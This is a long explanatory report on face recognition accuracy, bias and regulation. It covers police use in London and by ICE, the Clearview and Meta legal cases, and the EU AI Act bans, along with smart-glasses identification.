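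Police and vendors reply that a ban would mean losing the technology's benefits. Amazon told BuzzFeed News that its software had helped prevent human trafficking and reunite missing children with their families. Mark Rowley, who leads London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), said policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals", according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026).

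The Met has the best figures. Over six months, more than 470,000 people passed its cameras in Croydon, south London, and officers made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people scanned. One of those arrested was a registered sex offender who then went to prison for two years. Some of those arrested would have been caught anyway, but nobody can say how many without a comparison area.

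### Gender Shades tested a different task

The best-known evidence for the error objection comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested software that guesses whether a face is male or female, not face recognition. Two standard collections of test photos consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other), so Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced one from photos of 1,270 members of parliament in Africa and Europe. They used it to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The worst of the three got 34.7% of darker-skinned women wrong, while none got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong.

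This kind of software sorts each face into one of two categories. It doesn't compare templates or search a gallery, so the 34.7% is neither a false match rate nor a miss rate. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complained that people widely cited such studies as evidence against face recognition, which the studies had not tested. *Gender Shades* was still a fair warning, because both kinds of software learn from collections of photos, and a collection with few dark-skinned women can make either less accurate.

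The companies improved quickly after the first study published their error rates. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, all three had cut their error rates on darker-skinned women by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon's software, which the first study had not tested, got 31% of them wrong. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Amazon called the new study misleading and said that accuracy depends on what the software is predicting.

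### The quarrel over an 80% or 99% setting

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran a test, which cost $12.33, of how Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, performed at identification. It loaded 25,000 arrest photos into Rekognition and searched them for every member of Congress. At the default setting, Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members with someone police had arrested (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*).

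The FPIR was therefore about 5.2%. If Rekognition compared each member with each photo independently, its false match rate was about one in 470,000. At that rate, software searching an album of 300 friends would wrongly name a stranger less than once in a thousand searches.

People of colour made up 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches, or 11 of the 28. If race made no difference, a share that high would occur only about 1.5% of the time. The racial make-up of the arrest photos may explain part of the gap, because false matches mostly pair people of similar ancestry, but Snow did not report it.

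Amazon blamed the ACLU's 80% confidence setting. A spokesperson said 80% was acceptable for "hot dogs, chairs, animals" but that police should use at least 95%, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). Amazon then raised its recommended minimum to 99% in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Wood, 2018). Amazon repeated the test at 99% with a gallery of 850,000 faces and got no false matches, according to the CCTV User Group. The ACLU replied that Amazon's own website showed the 80% setting in an example of using faces to verify users' identity.

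Both results can be right because they come from different match thresholds. The percentages are similarity scores, not probabilities. Amazon's rerun found no false matches in 535 searches, which is good evidence that the true rate at its stricter threshold was below about 0.6%. But a stricter threshold also misses more of the people police are looking for, and the rerun did not measure how many.

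Amazon also did not require customers to follow its advice. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, the best-known police user of Rekognition, told Gizmodo in 2019 that it used no threshold. Its deputies looked through a short list of the closest faces, so neither the 80% nor the 99% threshold applied to their searches.

### What NIST found about race, sex and age

NIST examined the question on a far larger scale in 2019, testing 189 algorithms on 18 million photos of 8.5 million people. Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. On good-quality application photos, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China had low false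 positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training photos matter. Women, children and the elderly also had more false positives.

However, some of the most accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups, and NIST (2019) noted that the fairest algorithms were also among the most accurate. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, cited an analysis of these results titled "The Critics Were Wrong". The critics were wrong about a few products, but most of those tested did show a difference between groups, and the algorithm a police force uses may not be among the best.

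The gap had not closed by December 2025. NIST's latest explanation describes searches of a gallery of about 350,000 people. Each algorithm's threshold was set so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the gallery returned a false match. For one algorithm, the rate among East Asian women was about 200 times higher, or roughly 40%. The gallery held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which explains part of the difference, but a gap of around 60-fold remains. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

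NIST attributes the differences in false positive rates to training data that lacks diversity, and to developers who do not train their algorithms to equalise the rates. Poor photography is not the main cause, since these were good portraits. Bad lighting matters more for misses, because a camera can underexpose darker skin.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 a man stole watches worth $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police searched a photo gallery with a still from the shop's security camera, and the software ranked an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams ninth in its results. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked Williams from a set of six photos. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Williams, who was innocent, in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for almost 30 hours.

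A better threshold could not have prevented this, because a list of candidates has no threshold. Grother and colleagues point out that differences between groups in an algorithm's false positive rate do not matter in this kind of search. How people judge the candidates matters instead.

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, rates software as far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially people who are tired, hurried or untrained. He cites an experiment by White and colleagues in which participants reviewed lists of candidates like those that software returns. Participants made mistakes on more than half of the lists of adult faces. Passport officers did no better than students, but specially trained examiners did better. The usual safeguard against the software's mistakes is therefore a check by a person who is less accurate than the software. A more accurate algorithm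 can make this check harder because it finds more convincing lookalikes.

The police could have avoided the arrest by looking for other evidence, such as where Williams was at the time of the theft. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone on a face recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that followed directly from one. The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests involving face recognition across the country by January 2025. The real number is unknown, because police often don't tell defendants that they used the software.

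Williams later made both objections. He said that even if the software became accurate, "I don’t want my daughters’ faces to be part of some government database."

### The bans and withdrawals of 2018 to 2020

In December 2018 Google Cloud said it would not sell general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". San Francisco banned its city agencies from using the technology in May 2019. By August 2020, a dozen more cities and towns in California, Massachusetts and Maine had done the same, according to Selinger and Hartzog, and three states had barred police from using it with body cameras.

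The largest companies limited their sales of face recognition within a few days of each other in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM left the general-purpose face recognition business. Amazon stopped selling Rekognition to police for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was "a strong national law grounded in human rights". None of the three named an error rate at which it would resume sales.

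After these decisions, police could still buy face recognition from specialist companies such as NEC, Idemia and Cognitec, which had much of the market, and from Clearview, which wanted a larger share.

Some of the restrictions lasted longer than others:

- Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. In early 2024, however, the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI had begun a project using Rekognition.
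- IBM signed a contract in 2023 to build a biometrics system for the British government that included face matching for police. It said this was not the mass surveillance it had renounced.
- Microsoft tightened its terms in 2024 to stop US police from using its OpenAI service for face recognition.
- California's body camera moratorium expired at the start of 2023, and New Orleans partly reversed its ban in 2022, after a rise in violent crime.

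In 2022, Virginia replaced a near-ban on local police use of face recognition with an accuracy requirement. An algorithm must find at least 98% of correct matches in a NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups. The rule makes the objection about errors a legal requirement, but the 98% figure measures only how often an algorithm misses a correct match. An algorithm could meet it with a loose match threshold and still wrongly match many innocent people.

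### Live cameras in London

In live recognition, cameras on a van or in the street film people passing, and software compares every face with a police watchlist. When a comparison score reaches the match threshold, a nearby officer gets an alert and decides whether to stop the person. EU law now restricts this use, while the Met has expanded it.

University of Essex researchers observed six of the Met's trials in 2018 and 2019 and could confirm only eight of 42 alerts as correct.

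The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested the Met's newer NEC software in 2023, with about 400 volunteers walking past the cameras among the public. At a threshold of 0.60, the software detected 89% of the volunteers. It gave a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000 with 10,000 people on the watchlist, and about one in 60,000 with 1,000 people. Both figures work out to about one false match per 60 million comparisons, which is consistent with the formula for independent comparisons.

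In a stadium of 70,000 people, the 2023 software would raise about 12 false alarms with 10,000 names on its list. The best system of 2002 would have raised about 700 with only 300 names.

The threshold also affected fairness. At 0.60 and above, the NPL found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups, but at lower settings the software gave more false alerts for Black people. False alerts were so rare at the stricter settings that a test of this size could have missed a real difference.

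The Met has used a threshold of 0.64. It reports that in the year to September 2025 it scanned more than 3 million faces, received 2,077 alerts and made 962 arrests. It counted ten of the alerts, about 0.5%, as false, whereas the Essex researchers had been unable to confirm most of the alerts they saw. These figures don't show the miss rate, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past undetected.

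Eight of the ten people in the false alerts were Black. The Met considered the sample too small to draw conclusions from, but even if 40% of the people passing the cameras had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about 1% of the time. The make-up of the watchlists could explain the disparity, as it could in the ACLU's test. Whatever the cause, the disparity remained in a system that had become very accurate overall.

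### The stricter setting that police reversed

British police also search a national database of custody photos after a crime, using different software, from Cognitec. An NPL test published in December 2025 found that, at one of the system's looser settings, the FPIR was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

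The Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported that month that police leaders had known about the bias since September 2024. They had ordered a higher match threshold to reduce it, but withdrew the order the following month after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

The forces had lost three-quarters of their results. Some of those results were wrong, but the two percentages don't show how many. A false lead takes some of an investigator's time, but it may also send police to question the person wrongly matched. Forces therefore have a reason to prefer a looser setting than the people whose photos they search would choose.

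The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that showed no significant bias in independent testing. That may remove the conflict for a while, but it does not change who sets the threshold or their reasons for lowering it.

### Face recognition on officers' phones

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has gone furthest in using face recognition on people in the street. Its app, Mobile Fortify, became public in June 2025. An agent points a phone at someone, and the app searches government photos and returns a name, date of birth and immigration status. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) explains that the system behind the app was built for border crossings, where travellers hold still and carry documents officers can check.

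NEC supplies the algorithm for ICE's app, as it does for the Met's system. The Met's watchlist has thousands of names, while a related ICE app searches 250 million photos, according to Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026). At the false match rate in the NPL's test, each search of that many photos would return about four wrong people.

Human checks are also weaker. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE had told the committee that agents could treat a match as definitive and ignore evidence of US citizenship, including a birth certificate. In January 2026, 404 Media reported that agents in Oregon had scanned the same woman twice and received two different names, at least one of which was wrong.

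ICE has since made plans to give a face recognition app for checking immigration status to potentially more than a thousand local agencies, according to Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*. Raw Story calls the app the ICE Task Force Module and puts the number of police departments at over 1,200, in 32 states. Some local police already had access, according to Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*.

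In November 2026 London's Metropolitan Police also gave 100 officers phones with face recognition, for a trial that Privacy International (2026) says will last six months. The force plans to mount live face recognition cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year.

### The error objection after accuracy improved

London's live cameras gave ten false alerts in 3 million faces, so errors are a weak reason to ban them, although the disparity among those ten needs an explanation. Errors remain a strong objection where police choose from a list of candidates, lower the threshold to get more leads, or treat a match as proof. Those mistakes depend heavily on how police use the software, so a better algorithm will not be enough to prevent them.

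More searches can also cancel out the improvement. If the error rate falls to a tenth but police search ten times as often, they will make as many mistakes as before.

Campaigners have changed their emphasis accordingly. Big Brother Watch (2026), a British civil liberties group, objected to the Met's handheld trial because officers can scan people's faces without consent. It still cites racial bias and a wrongful arrest, but its main demand, which better accuracy would not meet, is that police stop using live recognition until Parliament passes a law on it.

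Selinger and Hartzog predicted in 2020 that officials would use face recognition more as it became more accurate. Police use has grown as they expected, but cheaper cameras and political pressure over crime and immigration would probably have increased it even if the software had not improved.

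## 2008 to 2026: what the laws restrict, and how late they took effect

The laws that have cost face recognition companies the most money date from 2008 and 2009, before Facebook began suggesting tags and the Carnegie Mellon team identified strangers from photos. The European Union's ban on collecting faces from the web took effect only in February 2025. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has agreed to pay more than $2 billion over software that suggested the names of people's friends. But there is no public sign that Clearview AI, which sells searches that identify strangers, has paid any of its European fines.

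### Illinois: consent before a template

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and left its customers wondering who would buy their prints. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly (2008) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of "hand or face geometry", but not photographs. A company can therefore store a million snapshots without triggering the act, and triggers it by turning one of them into a template. (Facebook argued that templates made from photographs were exempt too, and lost.)

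Before making a template, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting and why, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data. The act applies to private companies and individuals, but not to state or local agencies, or to contractors while they work for those agencies. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent, or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional.

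In 2019 the state's supreme court made suing much easier by ruling that a violation of the law was enough, without proof of further harm. A mother had sued the theme park company Six Flags for taking her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass, and the company argued that the boy had suffered no harm. The law firm Sidley (2019) quotes the judges as saying that "compliance should not be difficult" and reports their view that its cost would be small compared with the irreversible harm from careless handling. Commissioner Rosch had taken nearly the opposite position at the FTC in 2012, when he wanted evidence of substantial injury first.

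Facebook users in Illinois sued over Tag Suggestions in 2015. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, they complained that the company had scanned their faces without notice or consent. According to Courthouse News, they also complained that it had not told them how long it would keep the data. Neither complaint depended on whether the software suggested the right friend.

The judge rejected a first settlement of $550 million, partly because it discounted the act's damages too steeply, according to Orrick's *Court approves $650 million biometric privacy class action settlement* (2021). He approved $650 million in February 2021. By then about 1.6 million people had filed claims, and IAPP quotes his estimate that each would get at least $345, which is about a third of the act's $1,000 minimum. Paying every claimant the minimum would have cost Facebook about $1.6 billion.

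The settlement also required Facebook to comply fully with the act, according to Robbins Geller, one of the firms that sued. Facebook had already made face recognition opt-in in 2019. In November 2021 it announced that it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion people's templates, citing public concern and unclear rules. The lawsuit probably contributed to that decision, because it had exposed Facebook to possible damages for every Illinois resident's template, but Facebook did not say so.

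### Texas: much the same rule, enforced seven years later

Texas has a similar law. The law firm Hunton dates it to 2009, while JURIST's *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas* (2024) dates it to 2001. Legislators probably first passed the rule in 2001 and moved it to its present place in the state's code in 2009.

The law, as quoted by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, bars anyone from capturing a biometric identifier "for a commercial purpose" without first informing the person and getting their consent. Each violation can cost up to $25,000, but only the state's attorney general can sue.

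No attorney general did so until 2022, when Ken Paxton sued Meta over Tag Suggestions. In July 2024 Meta agreed to settle for $1.4 billion, paid over five years, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). The money was a penalty for past conduct, since Meta had announced the end of its tagging system about three months before the state sued. The Texas Attorney General nonetheless presented the settlement as a way to stop Meta from capturing Texans' biometric data without authorisation. The whole settlement equals roughly three days of Meta's 2024 revenue, which was about $164 billion.

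In May 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims over location tracking, private browsing, and voiceprints and face scans from products such as Google Photos. Google admitted no wrongdoing. The state announced a single total, so the settlement doesn't show how much Google paid over the face scans alone.

The Illinois and Texas laws apply to nearly the same conduct, yet the first suits against Facebook under each law came seven years apart. This is probably because Illinois let users sue, while in Texas only a state official could.

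### Clearview's European fines

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It treats a face template as sensitive data when it is used to identify someone, and a company may process such data only with explicit consent or under one of a few narrow exceptions. A company outside the EU must comply if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there.

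Regulators in several countries fined Clearview under the GDPR between 2022 and 2024. Italy, Greece and France each imposed €20 million, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying the first decision. These fines total about €96 million. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, links them to the later EU ban on scraping.

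Clearview has no office in the EU and says the GDPR does not apply to it. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 it was considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, which suggests the group thought the fines had achieved little.

Britain kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022. Clearview appealed, and the case has since gone back and forth:

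- In October 2023 a first tribunal found for Clearview. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the company's work fell within the law's geographical reach but outside its subject matter, so the regulator had no power to act.
- In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), it held that Clearview's processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that selling to foreign police does not exempt it.
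- In October 2026 the Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge to that ruling. No decision had appeared by early December.

The appeal depends on what counts as monitoring. Clearview says it does not monitor anyone's behaviour, and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). But a search can return years of pictures showing where a person went and with whom, which is closer to the usual meaning of monitoring than naming someone from one photo.

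The judges must also decide whether monitoring by Clearview's customers is enough to bring the company under British law, and if so, whether its work still falls outside that law because those customers are foreign governments. Privacy International, a campaign group that intervened in the case, argued that an exemption for governments does not extend to a private company that sells to them (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

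Even a defeat for Clearview would not settle whether the fine should stand. The Upper Tribunal sent that question back to the first tribunal, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026). More than four and a half years after the fine, the courts are still considering whether the regulator had the power to impose it.

### Clearview's American settlements

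Clearview has its headquarters in New York, so it could not avoid an American court by arguing that it was based abroad. The American Civil Liberties Union sued it under the Illinois act in 2020 and settled in May 2022. Clearview accepted a permanent order not to give private parties access to its database except in compliance with the act. It also agreed to let Illinois residents opt out and not to sell to Illinois police for five years.

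Since that settlement at the latest, Clearview's only customers have been federal and state agencies and their contractors, according to Judge Hamilton's federal appeal ruling in *In re* Clearview AI (2026). A state law that protects about 4% of Americans thus helped close the company's private market nationwide, but left its government market open almost everywhere outside that state.

A separate group of lawsuits sought money for nearly everyone in the United States whose face was in Clearview's database. The company could not afford a large payment, so in 2023 the lawyers agreed to an unusual deal in which those people would share the value of a 23% stake if Clearview was sold or listed on the stock market. A court-appointed official could instead demand 17% of its revenue since the deal's approval. At a reported valuation of $225 million, the stake was worth about $52 million, or 8% of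 what Facebook had paid to users in Illinois alone.

Public Citizen, a consumer group that represented two objectors, said the deal made people endorse the activity they had called unlawful, because they would gain only if Clearview prospered. A coalition of states complained that the deal did not stop Clearview from using their residents' faces, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

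The appeal court threw out the settlement in July 2026 because nobody from the group due the fewest shares had helped to negotiate it. Illinois residents were to receive ten shares each, Californians, New Yorkers and Virginians five, and everybody else one. Hamilton found nothing inherently wrong with paying people in equity or with leaving Clearview's business alone.

He also agreed that the claims from California, New York and Virginia were "novel and untested" compared with those from Illinois, because none of those three states' laws specifically targeted biometric data. In 2020, states across the country had general laws on privacy and unfair competition, but the Illinois act gave people a much stronger claim because legislators had written "face geometry" into it twelve years earlier.

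### The EU's two bans

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans some uses, and two of those bans, which took effect on 2 February 2025, cover face recognition.

**Untargeted scraping.** EU law bans AI systems that create or expand a face recognition database by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. The ban applies to both providers and users of these systems, as the law firm Freshfields notes, and it has no exception for the police. The European Commission's guidelines treat a search for pictures of one particular person as targeted, unlike a crawler that saves every face it finds. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. PimEyes has continued to operate in Germany despite the ban.

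**Live identification by police.** Police may not use live face recognition in public places, except where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in a listed serious crime, such as murder or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

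Even then, the country must have passed its own law allowing such use, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each operation in advance. In an emergency, the police can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours. A van like the ones London's Metropolitan Police use, with thousands of names on its watchlist, could operate in the EU only if every search met these conditions.

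The ban on live police use does not cover shops or stadiums, which data protection law regulates instead, or phones that check their owner's face. Police may still search recorded footage, subject to other rules in the act. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban on live police use rests on a different part of the EU treaties from the ban on scraping. As a result, Ireland and Denmark, which have special arrangements on police cooperation, may not be fully bound by the police ban.

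### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The AI Act sets requirements on testing, record-keeping and human oversight for systems it permits but classes as "high-risk". This class includes most systems for identifying people remotely, so it covers police searches of recorded footage. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

A few days before that date, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The law firm Cooley lists August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, but this is probably not a new delay, because the original act already contained that date for public systems in use before its main rules began. The postponement did not affect the two face recognition bans.

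The postponed rules include the act's only general accuracy requirement. A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its maker must state that level in the instructions. The delay left the bans in force, and they apply regardless of how accurate the software is.

The same amendments added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers general image generators as well as products designed for the purpose. According to Cooley, a developer breaks the rule if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its system and it lacks adequate safeguards. The new rule depends partly on what a system can produce, whereas the face recognition bans restrict a way of collecting pictures and a police practice.

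### Rite Aid's false alerts

Errors were central to the FTC's case against the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From at least 2012 until 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other offences. Its watchlist held tens of thousands of people. When the software reported a match, staff got an alert on a company phone. For most entries, Rite Aid instructed them to approach the customer, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. It also told staff not to reveal the system to customers.

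Many of the watchlist pictures were blurry stills from security cameras or employees' phones. The FTC alleged that a single picture produced more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. Another picture, which staff in the Bronx added in May 2020, produced more than 1,000 alerts over the next few months, 99% of them from the Los Angeles area. Anyone could have dismissed nearly all of these alerts just by comparing the two locations.

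Those 1,000 alerts were nearly 5% of the total for the period, so the system must have produced over 20,000. Nobody knows how many were false, because Rite Aid did not keep track. Its first supplier had expressly declined to vouch for the software's accuracy, and Rite Aid did not ask either supplier for test results.

American law forbids business practices that cause customers substantial injury they cannot reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injury. The FTC did not need an error rate to argue that Rite Aid had broken this rule by failing to take reasonable steps against foreseeable false matches. Staff had followed customers, searched them and accused them of theft in front of their families.

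An order that the FTC announced in December 2023 barred Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security or surveillance, and required it to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid would need proof that any similar system was accurate before using it in future, and would have to shut the system down if errors put customers at risk.

Rite Aid replied that this had been a pilot in a "limited number of stores" and had ended more than three years earlier, according to VentureBeat. The chain had more than 2,000 stores, so hundreds of them could still be a limited number. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so it will never have to show that a system meets the order's conditions.

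The timing does not support Rosch's argument that the FTC could safely wait for harm. He wrote his dissent in 2012, and Rite Aid was already using the software that year. The FTC acted 11 years later, three years after Rite Aid stopped using the system.

### Which rules mention accuracy

The Illinois and Texas laws do not mention accuracy, and neither do the EU's two bans. (The GDPR does require personal data to be accurate, but it sets no error rate for matching faces.) Four of the other rules do deal with accuracy:

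- Virginia's rule for local police, with its 98% minimum, is the only one with a number.
- Washington State's law on government use requires suppliers to let outsiders test their software for accuracy and for differences between groups. It sets no pass mark.
- The Rite Aid order demanded proof of accuracy, but it gave no figure and bound only one company.
- The AI Act's high-risk rules ask for an "appropriate" level from December 2027.

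Virginia's figure is a minimum that the software must reach, not a trigger for the rule, which applies to any local police use of the software. The other requirements also aim to keep bad software out of use. These requirements become easier to meet as the technology improves. None of the rules described here adds a safeguard when error rates fall low enough to make naming strangers practical.

The table counts years from August 2011, when the Carnegie Mellon team demonstrated its results.

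| Rule | Trigger | In force | Years from August 2011 | First major result (years after August 2011) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on unfair business practices | Substantial injury that customers cannot avoid | 1938 | 73 before | Rite Aid order, 2023 (12.4) |
| Illinois act | Making a face template without written consent | October 2008 | 2.8 before | Facebook settlement, 2021 (9.6) |
| Texas act | Capturing face geometry for a commercial purpose without consent | 2009 | about 2 before | Meta settlement, 2024 (13.0) |
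| GDPR | Processing face templates without explicit consent or another exception | May 2018 | 6.8 after | First fine on Clearview, 2022 (10.6) |
| Virginia police rule | Use by local police | July 2022 | 10.9 after | None known |
| AI Act bans | Untargeted scraping; live identification by police | February 2025 | 13.5 after | None known |
| AI Act high-risk rules | Selling or using a high-risk system | December 2027 | 16.3 after | Not yet in force |

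### Early laws, late enforcement

Illinois is the best evidence that a consent rule can work early even if legislators don't predict how the technology will develop. They were mainly worried about fingerprints collected at checkouts, but the act covered Tag Suggestions from the day Facebook launched it, and nobody had to show how accurate the software was or that it was harmful. European regulators used the data protection law that preceded the GDPR in much the same way to get tagging suspended in 2012.

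Consent laws also affected some products that were never challenged in court. When Google released a feature in 2018 that matched selfies with faces in paintings, it left out users in Illinois and Texas. This is a sign that such laws work, but also a drawback, because hardly anyone needs protection from being matched with a painting.

The complaint that the laws came too late applies to their enforcement. Illinois and Texas had their rules in place before the 2011 demonstrations, but the first large payment came nine and a half years after the demonstrations, when FindFace, PimEyes and Clearview had all launched. Clearview's gallery has grown more than twentyfold since regulators first objected.

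A more serious objection is that the laws have mostly been applied to the wrong companies. Meta's two settlements total $2.05 billion for a feature that searched among friends, and Meta never released a search for strangers. Companies that did release one have paid far less. Facebook could have asked its users for permission through their accounts, but Clearview has no practical way of asking the people in its pictures. For Clearview, a consent rule therefore amounts to a ban, which works only if somebody can enforce it.

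Where a company is based seems to matter more than how a rule is written. Clearview gave up its private customers under an Illinois consent law because American courts had jurisdiction over it, but it has resisted European regulators applying stricter rules. The EU's newer ban is more specific than the GDPR, but it is also hard to enforce against PimEyes, whose owners have moved the business outside the EU.

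The other large gap is government use. Clearview can still sell to federal agencies, and the Illinois act does not apply to the police. If an immigration agent scans someone on a street in Chicago, that person cannot sue the agency under the act, even if the app returns the wrong name.

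## 2021 to 2026: smart glasses and general AI models that can name people

On 2 November 2021, about eight months after a judge approved its settlement with users in Illinois, Meta announced that it would turn off face recognition on Facebook. In the following years, two students connected a pair of Meta's glasses to a public face search engine, and general AI models became able to recognise some people in photos. By January 2026, Meta was putting the parts of a new face recognition system, built for smart glasses, on its customers' phones.

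### Why Meta stopped in 2021

Meta decided to end face recognition on Facebook even though more than a third of the site's daily users had opted in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook to shut down facial recognition system and delete data* (2021). Jerome Pesenti, Meta's vice president of artificial intelligence, gave reasons unrelated to accuracy.

Pesenti did not rule out bringing face recognition back. SiliconANGLE's *Following growing concern, Meta will shut down its face recognition system* (2021) quotes him as wanting to limit it to "a narrow set of use cases", such as helping people back into a locked account. He also thought it was most valuable when it ran privately on a person's own device.

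After the shutdown, Facebook's automatic photo descriptions for blind people no longer named the people shown. Pesenti acknowledged that the names had been useful but said Meta had to weigh this benefit against the public's concerns, according to ETCentric's *Meta Halts Face Recognition Opt-In, Continues Development* (2021).

Some people doubted the stated reasons. Bernoff, who reprinted Pesenti's post with commentary, pointed out that leaked documents had just embarrassed the company and that it needed good publicity. EFF attributes the decision to legal and financial consequences. These explanations are compatible, and Meta has never said how much each mattered.

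### I-XRAY

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, used Meta's Ray-Ban glasses and a system they called I-XRAY to identify strangers on the Boston subway. The glasses supplied the video, the face search engine PimEyes found other pictures of the same people, and a language model helped turn the results into names and personal details. Their video of the experiment went viral. They did not release the software, and they explained how people could remove themselves from the services it relied on.

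The students did not publish an error rate. Their video of successful identifications can't show how often the system found nobody or gave a stranger the wrong name, so I-XRAY is much weaker evidence about accuracy than the Carnegie Mellon experiments of 2011. It is better evidence about how much work it takes to identify strangers. The Carnegie Mellon team had to collect hundreds of thousands of photos before it could search for anyone, whereas Nguyen and Ardayfio could subscribe to a gallery that somebody else had built.

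Meta responded by pointing to the small white light on the frame that shows when the glasses are recording, according to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026). The light is a weak safeguard because a passer-by has to notice it and know what it means, and some people physically disable it, according to Horne (2026) in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*. More importantly, the light only shows that the camera is on, so passers-by who see it still can't tell whether the wearer is identifying them.

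Meta had not built face search into these glasses, but that did not protect the people on the subway, because any camera that can send pictures to a phone can be used with another company's face search engine.

### NameTag

Meta considered adding face recognition to the first version of its smart glasses in 2021 but left it out because of technical difficulties and ethical concerns. It returned to the idea in early 2025. On 13 February 2026, The New York Times reported, citing internal documents and people involved, that Meta was planning a feature called Name Tag, possibly for release by the end of the year. It would let wearers ask Meta's AI assistant who someone was.

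A memo from May 2025 set out a plan to offer the feature first to attendees of a conference for the blind and then to the public, but the conference launch never happened. The memo also recommended launching in a "dynamic political environment", when the groups most likely to object would be busy with other things. Meta told the newspaper that it was "still thinking through options" and would take a thoughtful approach before releasing anything.

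The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission the same day. EPIC (2026) asked the commission to stop the feature before launch and argued that it would be an unfair and deceptive practice. Commissioner Rosch had advised the opposite in 2012. In March three senators sent Meta questions to answer by 6 April.

On 4 June WIRED reported that much of the system was already on people's phones. Its reporters had examined the Meta AI app, which is used with the glasses and had been downloaded more than 50 million times. Three AI models had been in the app since as early as January. One detected faces, another cropped them, and the third turned each face into a template that the app could compare with others stored on the phone. The system was designed to alert wearers when it recognised someone, but Meta had not switched it on.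 By May the app contained text that renamed the feature "Connections" and invited people to "remember the people you met".

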